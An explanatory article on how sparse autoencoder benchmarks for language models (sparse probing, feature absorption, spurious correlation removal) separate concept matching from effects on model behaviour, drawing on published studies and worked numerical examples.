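# What sparse autoencoder benchmarks reward: matching concepts in the world or changing model behaviour

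## Sparse autoencoders and two meanings of "causal feature"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, hoping to split those activations into parts a person can interpret. At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The individual entries in that list, called neurons, are poor units to study because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

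The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which works because each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the activation, the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all the coefficients a are zero on any one token. An SAE is an attempt to recover this sum when the experimenter can see only x.

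### What an SAE computes

The encoder half of an SAE maps x to a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder half turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and dᵢ is that latent's decoder direction, the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

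‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to the sum of the latent activations multiplied by λ, which pushes most of them to zero. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Some newer designs drop the penalty and impose sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps only the k largest activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs had 32 latents for every dimension of the activation and an L0 between 80 and 320.

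This loss has no term for gender, tense or any other concept. Training often produces interpretable latents anyway, but nobody can check them against the true features of a real language model, because those features are unknown. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason the field compares SAEs by proxy metrics.

The standard proxy is reconstruction quality at a given sparsity, but it can mislead. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight metrics in four groups, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) imagine an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It could have a separate latent for every activation, so it would reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing. Korznikov and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some common and most rare. Three of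 the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance.

### Which way the cause runs

If reconstruction is not enough, a metric has to bring in concepts from outside and specify how a good latent should relate to them. "Causal feature" can mean either that a concept causes the latent to activate or that the latent causes a change in the model's behaviour.

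In the concept-matching sense, the causal direction is from the text to the latent. A latent is a good feature if it is active when a concept is present and does not merely follow something correlated with the concept. In the behaviour-changing sense, the latent affects the language model's output, and altering it changes that output in the expected, specific way.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, November 2024) makes nearly this distinction. It divides disentanglement into a correlational aspect, detecting interpretable concepts, and a causal aspect, being able to modify the model's behaviour in targeted ways. "Correlational" is perhaps too weak a word for detection, since a latent can correlate strongly with a concept and still be about something else.

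Reasoning seems to be a real case of this. Researchers have looked for "reasoning latents" by picking latents that are more active on reasoning than on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests such candidates by injecting tokens into the input and using a language model to search for counterexamples. It concludes that a difference in activation is not enough to show that a latent represents reasoning. Its stylised analysis suggests that this is because sparsity can favour a simple, stable cue that accompanies reasoning. The conclusion applies to single latents chosen by their activations, so many latents could still carry the information jointly.

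A latent could be good in both senses, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the same latent rarely scores high on their measures of both roles.

### Probes, ablations and interchange interventions

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear. The experimenter runs the language model on labelled text, records the activations (or the latents), and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The probe is separate from the language model, which stays frozen.

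Zero ablation sets a latent's activation to zero, which subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the reconstruction or from the model's original activation. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues prefer it for their new metrics because it is demanding. Zeroing latents removes a concept's influence only if the experimenter has found all the latents that carry it, whereas steering strongly with a few key latents may change the model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many.

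An interchange intervention gives a feature the value it takes on a different input. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, use cities as an example. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt about Tokyo and records the values of the features thought to encode the country. The experimenter then runs the model on a base prompt about Toronto, replacing those features' values with the ones from Tokyo. If the features do encode the country, the model should now say that Toronto is in Japan. This test is harder to pass by accident than an ablation test, because almost any damage to the model can stop it from answering "Canada" but is unlikely to make it answer "Japan".

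After an ablation or an interchange, the experimenter must choose where to measure the effect. They can let the language model run on and read its next word, or they can give the altered activation to a probe, in which case no later layer of the language model needs to run. In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues apply the probe directly to the SAE's output, so a latent's effect on the probe is the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with the probe's weights, times the difference in the latent's mean activation between texts with and without the concept. They correctly call this a causal effect, but it is an effect on a classifier that the experimenters built. It is a third quantity, and it does not establish that the latent matches the concept or that the language model would behave differently.

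### A constructed example

Suppose we have 1,000 invented biographies, half of nurses and half of professors, in which gender and profession are correlated. This pairing comes from Bias in Bios, a real dataset that Karvonen and colleagues use. An SAE has two latents, A and B, each either off (0) or on (1), with decoder directions at right angles. Latent A is on for every woman's biography and no man's. Latent B responds to hospital words, some first names and the phrase "caring for".

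| Group | Biographies | A is on for | B is on for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 400 | 400 | 360 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Female professors | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Male professors | 400 | 0 | 40 |

The language model now has to begin the second sentence with "She" or "He". Suppose the log-odds of "She" are 4B − 2, and B affects nothing else in the output. The probability of "She" is then 0.88 with B on and 0.12 with B off. Latent A is not in the formula because nothing later in the model uses its direction.

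Latent A passes the concept-matching test without error, and would do so on any other mix of biographies. But zeroing it does not change the text the model writes.

Latent B, by contrast, has a large and specific effect on the model's output but matches no concept well. Zeroing it lowers the probability of "She" from 0.88 to 0.12 on all 510 biographies where it was active. As a gender detector, it is right on 810 of the 1,000 biographies, only 10 more than guessing gender from profession. In a balanced sample, with 250 people in each group and the same activation rates, its accuracy falls from 81 to 67.5 per cent for gender and from 83 to 72.5 per cent for profession.

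A linear gender probe puts its weight on A's direction and is always right. Zeroing A makes the probe label everyone a man, which lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent, but the model's pronouns do not change. A profession probe that sees only these two latents does best on the original sample by following B, which gives 83 per cent accuracy. Zeroing B lowers that probe's accuracy to 50 per cent too, although B is not a profession latent. Zeroing a latent can therefore have a large effect on a probe without changing the model's behaviour, even when the latent does not match the probe's concept.

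### History: decodable does not mean used

Latent A shows a problem that researchers knew from probes before they applied SAEs to language models. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation. The experimenter trains the probe separately from the model, and the probe's accuracy score doesn't reflect the task the model was originally performing. A high score means that the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it.

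In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this into an experiment on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated the process with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the resulting representation to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

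The starts and ends of phrases were easy to decode, at 85 and 83 per cent against a guessing rate of about 59. Removing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 per cent to 94.2 and 94.3. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while the random control left it at 89.7, so BERT evidently does use parts of speech at that point. Removing dependency labels (the grammatical links between words) caused the biggest drop, to 7.1 per cent, but the random control alone reduced accuracy to 12.3, so the result is weak evidence about syntax. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe decoded a property and how much accuracy the model lost when it was removed.

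The correlation covers only six properties, and the experiment tests only the last step before the output. The researchers suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Belinkov contrasts this experiment with a 2018 one by Giulianelli and colleagues, in which adjusting a model's representations with the gradients of a probe for subject-verb agreement improved the model's own agreement. Probes therefore sometimes find information that the model uses, but a probe's accuracy does not show whether it has done so.

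*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what affects predictions in vision transformers, a type of image model, that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. The distinction is now common in the field, and the definition of mechanistic interpretability in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) excludes probing alone.

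### The same gap among SAE latents

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to SAEs in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They used a probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a factual statement is true while the prompt tells the model to answer falsely. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by how closely each decoder direction aligns with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

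Next they zeroed sets of 16 latents and let the model continue running. Zeroing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for random latents. Zeroing the probe-only latents had the larger effect on the probe's readout, a relative shift of 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the latents on both lists.

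The latents on both lists have some built-in advantage because they were chosen partly by the output's sensitivity to them. Sensitivity doesn't fully explain the advantage, since latents chosen by sensitivity alone flipped only about 5 per cent of answers. Large effects on the probe can also coincide with large effects on behaviour. When Tiwari and colleagues chose latents by their actual contribution to the probe's output, which takes into account how strongly each one fires, that set moved the probe most (0.40) and flipped the most answers (18 per cent). These results all come from one layer of one model.

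The distinction changes what we can conclude from an ablation. Brinkmann and colleagues looked in Llama-3-8B for latents that carry grammatical concepts, such as number and gender, across languages. When they ablated the latents that several languages share, the accuracy of their probes fell to 61 per cent on average, which they took to suggest that language models rely on shared representations. The drop shows only that the probes relied on those latents. The evidence about the model comes from another experiment, in which they clamped such latents to unusual values while the model translated sentences and then examined the translations.

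### Three questions to ask of a metric

Much of the confusion goes away if we ask, for each SAE metric, what the experimenter intervenes on, what they measure, and where the labels come from.

| Measurement | Intervenes on | Reads out | Source of labels | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the latent follow the concept? | Nothing | The latent's activation | Annotated text | Concept-matching sense |
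| Does ablation hurt a probe? | The latent | The probe's output | Annotated text, which also trained the probe | Neither sense directly |
| Does ablation or interchange change the answer? | The latent, inside the running model | The language model's output | The experimenter's account of what should change | Behaviour-changing sense |

Probes and interchange interventions both depend on labels, a point people tend to overlook. Belinkov points out that a probe can only look for a property somebody has already defined, which in practice means one that annotated datasets cover. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the same limit in their own metrics, since people chose the concepts and the model's internal representations may not match them. For an interchange intervention, the expected answer may be that Toronto is in Japan, which no dataset records. Chaudhary and Geiger derive that answer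 from a hypothesis about what the altered features represent, so a failure can mean that the features are bad or that the hypothesis is wrong.

Scores based on labels also depend on how the labels are correlated. If the 1,000 biographies had contained only female nurses and male professors, a perfect gender latent and a perfect nursing latent would have been active for exactly the same people, and no score computed from those labels alone could have distinguished them.

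## Sparse probing: can a few latents identify a labelled concept?

Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents predict a label that people have attached to a text. It does not intervene on the language model, so it tests only concept matching, and only to the extent that the labels separate the concept from whatever correlates with it.

### Computing the score

The version in SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. They cover professions (Bias in Bios), product categories and sentiment (Amazon Reviews), human languages (Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament), programming languages (GitHub) and news topics (AG News). In each task, the probe must distinguish one class from others in the same dataset, such as nurses from other professions. Each task has 4,000 texts for training the probe and 1,000 for testing it.

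For each task, the experimenter runs the first 128 tokens of every text through the language model and the SAE, then averages each latent's activation over the tokens, which gives each text one number per latent. The experimenter compares each latent's average on the positive texts with its average on the negative texts and keeps the k latents with the largest difference. The experimenter then trains a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) to predict the label from those k numbers alone. The score is its accuracy on the test texts.

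Karvonen and colleagues run sparse probing with k set to 1, 2 and 5. They concentrate on k = 1 because someone trying to interpret an SAE would like each concept to have its own latent. The probe also contributes least at k = 1, since with a single input it can only choose a cut-off and which side of it indicates the concept.

### From neurons to latents

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed sparse probing to study neurons. They probed for more than 100 features, including parts of speech and the occupations of famous people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe that uses very few neurons shows which ones predict the feature, and they argued that it also has too little capacity to memorise patterns that merely correlate with the feature.

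A sparse probe can still pick up a correlate of the concept if a single neuron follows that correlate, as several neurons in the study did. The neurons that identified athletes in a given sport responded to anything about the sport, except the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to text about Canada. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score.

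When k is larger, a probe may identify a concept even if no single neuron represents it. For example, a probe for living female footballers might do well with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football. Averaging activations over tokens also loses information about which tokens a neuron responds to, so a neuron that responds only to French nouns and one that responds only to French verbs can both identify French documents.

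For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues treated a good probing score as the start of an investigation. They set neurons that seemed to respond to a whole context, such as French text, to zero and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting words. In the smallest model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and hardly affected other contexts. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2 per cent.

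Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, carried the idea over to SAEs with 61 yes-or-no datasets. They fitted a separate one-input logistic regression to every latent and recorded the lowest loss that any of them achieved:

min over i, w, b of the average of −y log σ(wzᵢ + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b))

Here y is the label (0 or 1), zᵢ is the value of latent i before the activation function, w and b are the probe's two parameters, and σ turns a number into a probability. On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs, and both scored much better than individual entries of the model's activation. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the metric improved throughout training, although training used no labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the metric depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural. They also measured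 the effects of ablating latents, but as a separate metric, and the probing score that SAEBench adopted does not include ablation.

### When a correlate scores as well as the concept

Suppose a task is to pick out the sports stories among 1,000 news articles. One latent responds to sport, but is wrong on 4 per cent of sports stories and 4 per cent of other articles. Another detects scores written as two numbers, such as "3–1", without error. Most sports stories contain such a score, and few other stories do.

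| Articles | Number | Sport latent is on for | Result latent is on for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, with a result | 475 | 456 | 475 |
| Sport, no result | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| Other, with a result | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Other, no result | 475 | 19 | 0 |

The sport latent correctly classifies 960 articles as sports or not sports, and the result latent correctly classifies 950. Chanin estimates that two single runs of SAEBench's probing test at k = 1 must differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be reliable, so this one-point gap would be hard to detect in practice.

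The selection step can pick the wrong latent, because it ranks latents by the raw difference in average activation. If both latents have an activation of 1 when they are on, the difference is 0.92 for the sport latent and 0.90 for the result latent, so the probe gets the sport latent. But if the result latent has an activation of 2 when it is on, its difference is 1.8 and the probe gets that latent instead. The SAE then scores 95 per cent on sport, the same as it would without a sport latent.

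A test with 250 articles in each of the four groups would expose the problem. The sport latent would still classify 96 per cent of the articles correctly, but the result latent would classify only 50 per cent correctly, which is no better than chance.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a problem of choosing negative examples. In a dataset for detecting politicians, a neuron that responds to anything political will pass if the dataset contains only people's names, and a neuron that responds to any person will pass if the negatives are random words. SAEBench avoids the crudest version of this problem by comparing biographies with biographies and news with news. Karvonen and colleagues also drop the first 150 characters of each GitHub file as a rough way to exclude licence headers, which a probe could otherwise use instead of the code. But gender still correlates with profession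 in the biographies, so a gender latent can earn part of the score for nursing.

### How SAEs score in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Their sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range across designs, widths and levels of sparsity, so the metric did little to distinguish them. Karvonen and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues had already called their own probing metric "quite noisy", even with 61 datasets.

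Every SAE clearly beat a baseline in which the probe gets k raw entries of the residual stream instead of k latents. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. The baseline scored 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In Chanin's runs, one of Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs for that layer, with 65,000 latents, averaged 0.72 at k = 1 and 0.85 at k = 5.

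But 0.65 is a low baseline. Gurnee and colleagues explain that nothing in the architecture ties features to individual entries of the residual stream, so there is no particular reason to expect one entry to track a concept. Beating the baseline shows that SAE latents follow the labels better than more or less arbitrary axes do. Many of the labels are also easy to predict from the words themselves. A probe on the whole residual stream reached 94 per cent on a trained Pythia model and 84 per cent on one with random weights.

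The differences between designs depend on sparsity. In the usual range of L0, roughly 40 to 200, the Matryoshka SAE, a hierarchical design that learns general and specific latents together, had the best probing scores. But the best scores overall at k = 1 came from the old ReLU design with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. This is odd, because the same design was the worst at preserving the language model's predictions and scored below the others on most of SAEBench's metrics. Its L0 was also above the range of 20 to 200 where earlier work had found the most interpretable latents.

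A possible explanation for the higher scores of less sparse SAEs is that they can keep a general latent active alongside more specific ones, and the tasks test for general concepts such as "French" or "sport". The highest-scoring SAEs are outside the sparsity range where researchers usually look for readable latents. The result also conflicts with the advantage that Gao and colleagues found for TopK on GPT-2 small, although the two studies used different models, datasets and ways of choosing a latent.

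### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A good sparse probing score doesn't show that the SAE is useful for finding the concept, because someone who wants a detector could instead train a probe on the model's full activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares probes on SAE latents with probes on full activations across 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks range from recognising the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence logically entails another.

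They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that favours using few latents. For the baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier directly on the activations, including plain logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

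Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have overstated how well SAEs perform. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They compared a practitioner who could use SAE probes with one who could not. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner with SAE probes chose one on 14 of the 113 datasets and had slightly worse test results on average than the practitioner without them.

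SAEs had a better chance of helping where data are poor, because a basis of meaningful latents might keep a probe from fitting noise. To test this, the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels. Flipped labels made the validation data unreliable, so in that setting they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these settings. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B, where SAEs had no overall advantage.

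The validation procedure puts the SAEs at a disadvantage, because each extra probe is another chance to pick one that merely fits the validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly on test scores, the SAEs still did worse.

An SAE probe can do worse than a probe on the full activation even if its latents match concepts well. The full-activation probe can combine thousands of numbers, and it can also use correlates of the label that are present in both the training and the test data. In the experiments most relevant to concept matching, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the kind of text between training and testing for eight datasets, for example by translating the test sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probe.

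In the "living room" task, for example, the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the phrase was translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Calling this a failure may be harsh, since the original task was to find an English phrase and the latent did so almost perfectly. But if the concept is a living room, the latent matches only one way of referring to it, which English test data could not have revealed.

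Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant latents were worsening the probe's performance. They had a language model, o1, rank eight latents for each of three tasks by how relevant their descriptions seemed, then dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the drop from moving to new texts. The descriptions were also unreliable. On the French test, the best of the eight "living room" latents was described as responding to laboratory equipment.

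Even so, SAEBench now includes a second probing test, sae-probes, which uses the 113 datasets and cross-validated logistic regression. Chanin found in his audit that this test was the most reliable of the quality metrics he examined.

### What the best latent was following

An SAE probe can consist of one latent, so an experimenter can look at what else activates it. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model describe the best single latent for each dataset. Several of these latents had excellent scores, but their descriptions matched something correlated with the labelled concept rather than the concept itself.

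| Task | AUC of the best latent | What the latent appears to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Is this historical figure male? | 0.892 | References to women |
| Does the headline date from Obama's presidency? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
| Did a person or ChatGPT-3.5 write this? | 0.816 | Full stops and other punctuation |
| Is this news article on a given topic? (three tasks) | 0.988 to 0.991 | The length of the text |

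The latent for historical figures is a reasonable match with its sign reversed, since it is inactive when the text is about a man. The punctuation latent is predictive because of a flaw in the data. The ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop, and the human texts more often end in a space.

The news tasks are the most worrying. The same latent ranked first in all three, although its automatic description mentions mathematical and programming notation, and it also scored perfectly on a task about whether a text is short. An AUC of 0.99 for a news topic can evidently come from a latent that has nothing to do with news. AG News is also one of SAEBench's five original datasets, but the original test averages over the first 128 tokens instead of relying on the last one, so the same shortcut may not work there.

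Label errors can have the opposite effect, making a good latent look mediocre. On CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent that seems to respond to bad grammar had an AUC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent false positives were sentences like "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with the label on 25 per cent of them. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent did better than a 128-latent probe, which in turn did much better than logistic regression on the activations. The other two had learned more from the faulty labels.

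This is about the best evidence for SAEs in the study, although all three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels. Logistic regression could also expose the same flaws in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical, and many really were ungrammatical. They also ran the human-or-ChatGPT classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that its output was highest on punctuation. They still credit SAEs with some advantage, because descriptions of the latents are already available and a person can examine each latent in an SAE probe separately.

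### Google DeepMind's result and the case for SAEs

At about the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) reports that ordinary linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Probes on single latents couldn't fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

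The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these generalised worse than probes on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information, which no choice of latents could recover. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. The team's findings agree with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, but the two studies are not fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

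Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, however, reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at spotting text about biological weapons. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest activation, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then gave the baseline an equivalent improvement, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 per cent. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins on the 46 datasets in their results table, although they describe the sample as 60, so the differences come from only a few datasets.

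Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also found that SAE probes beat the baseline on safety-related datasets. Their probes used every latent, with each converted to on or off. However, their baseline used a single token, and Kantamneni and colleagues found in their own tests that the on-or-off conversion made SAE probes worse.

A more general defence is that probing is the wrong use for an SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the negative results concern concepts that were already named and labelled. When labels exist, training a classifier directly is hard to beat. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the full stops in the ChatGPT data. Kantamneni and colleagues partly concede this, saying that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.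 If so, detection accuracy is a poor measure of how many true features an SAE has found.

### Feature absorption: from spelling to a probe direction

A latent can also match a concept on nearly every text and miss it on a few for no apparent reason. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one cause, feature absorption, which arises when one concept implies another. The word "snake" always starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for "snake" and another for "starts with S" would need both to be active on that word. The SAE can activate one fewer latent if the "snake" latent also adds the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" latent stays off.

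The general latent then activates on words that start with S, except for "snake" and some others. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that is active on 95 per cent of the tokens starting with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5 per cent. Such a gap barely lowers the sparse probing score. If half of the test tokens start with S and the latent never activates on the other half, its accuracy is still 97.5 per cent.

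To measure absorption, the experimenter trains a linear probe for each first letter on the model's activations, then uses sparse probing to find the main latents for that letter. A letter may have several main latents because an SAE can split "starts with S" into, say, separate latents for capital and small letters. The experimenter then looks for tokens where the probe detects the letter but the main latents don't fully capture it, and checks which other latents account for the rest.

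The 2024 version relied partly on the language model's behaviour. The experimenters ablated the suspected absorbing latent and measured the effect on the model's ability to spell the word. This worked only in the early and middle layers, because by the later layers the model has already copied the information about the letter from the word to the final token, where it produces the answer. Ablating anything at the word then has no effect, whether or not absorption has occurred.

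Karvonen and colleagues wanted a metric for every layer, so they replaced the ablation with a projection. For a token whose activation is x, with p as the probe's direction scaled to length 1, they calculate

M = sum of zᵢ(dᵢ · p) over the main latents

A = sum of zᵢ(dᵢ · p) over the absorbing latents

absorption = A / (A + M)

where zᵢ is a latent's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction, also of length 1. The score applies only if the probe classifies the token correctly and M is smaller than x · p, the activation's own projection onto the probe direction. Otherwise it is zero. The final figure is the average over all the test tokens that the probe gets right.

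Suppose the activation for "snake" has a projection of 10. The "starts with S" latent contributes 2, the "snake" latent contributes 6, and two unrelated latents contribute 0.5 each. Then M is 2, A is 7 and the absorption score is 7/9, or 0.78. The unrelated latents count because SAEBench sets the formula's optional thresholds for excluding weak contributors so low that they exclude nothing. Any other active latent with a positive projection counts as absorbing.

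The new metric detects partial absorption, where the general latent is weakly active, and absorption spread across several latents. The older version could miss both. The new metric also gives the same score for the same latents and activations in any layer, whereas the ablation test would detect no absorption in a late layer.

Karvonen and colleagues' absorption metric no longer measures anything the language model does. They replaced a latent's effect on the model's spelling with its effect on a linear probe. The term zᵢ(dᵢ · p) is the effect that zeroing latent i would have on a probe with weights p. The first-letter labels now determine what counts as absorption. This moves the metric away from measuring changes in behaviour and towards concept matching, because what remains to be tested is whether the main latents cover all the tokens that the concept covers.

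First letters suit that question unusually well because whether a token starts with S is a matter of fact, so the labels contain no mistakes of the kind in CoLA. A low absorption score is therefore fairly good evidence that the letter's main latents miss few of the tokens that start with it. But a high score no longer shows that the model gets its spelling information from the absorbing latents, which the 2024 test could show in the layers where it worked.

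SAEBench groups absorption and sparse probing together as tests of concept detection, but they rank the ReLU design very differently. ReLU had the most absorption of any design, even though it beat some of the others at k = 1 probing. Making the SAEs wider increased absorption in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A wider SAE can give more individual words their own latents, and a more general latent may then fail to fire on those words.

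## Spurious correlation removal: can ablating latents debias a classifier?

Unlike sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) alters the activations. The experimenter trains a probe on texts in which two labels always coincide, so that the probe relies partly on the wrong one, then zeroes a few latents and checks whether the probe does better on texts where the labels don't always coincide. SCR automates an earlier experiment called SHIFT, in which people chose the latents by reading the text that activated them.

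### SHIFT: a person chooses what to ablate

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) for classifiers that rely on an unintended signal. Most earlier remedies need some labelled examples in which the intended and unintended signals disagree. SHIFT is for cases without such examples, for instance because the examples of each class come from a different source.

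Their test used Bias in Bios. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model whose weights stayed frozen. The probe received the residual stream at the end of the fifth layer, averaged over the tokens of the biography. There were SAEs on the embedding (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. A latent could therefore be several layers upstream of the probe. Zeroing it changed the input to the layers in between, so part of the language model was in the causal path, although its next-word predictions played no role in the score.

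To find candidates, Marks and colleagues estimated how much each latent mattered to the classifier:

effect of latent i = L(x with zᵢ set to 0) − L(x)

Here L is the negative log of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Computing each latent's effect on L exactly would take a separate run for every latent, so they approximated it from gradients at ten points between the latent's value and zero. By this estimate, 67 latents had a large enough effect.

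For each latent, they then inspected the texts that activated it most and the words whose predicted probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to profession and zeroed those. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a latent that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They used no labels from the balanced set in this process.

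| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining the probe | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. Concept bottleneck probing is a rival method in which the probe's only inputs are a biography's similarities to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set.

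A skyline is the score of a method given extra labelled information, used as an approximate upper limit. The two skylines here used the balanced set's gender labels to choose what to remove. The feature skyline zeroed the 55 latents with the largest effect on gender accuracy, and the neuron skyline set 55 neurons to their average values. Marks and colleagues also wanted to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

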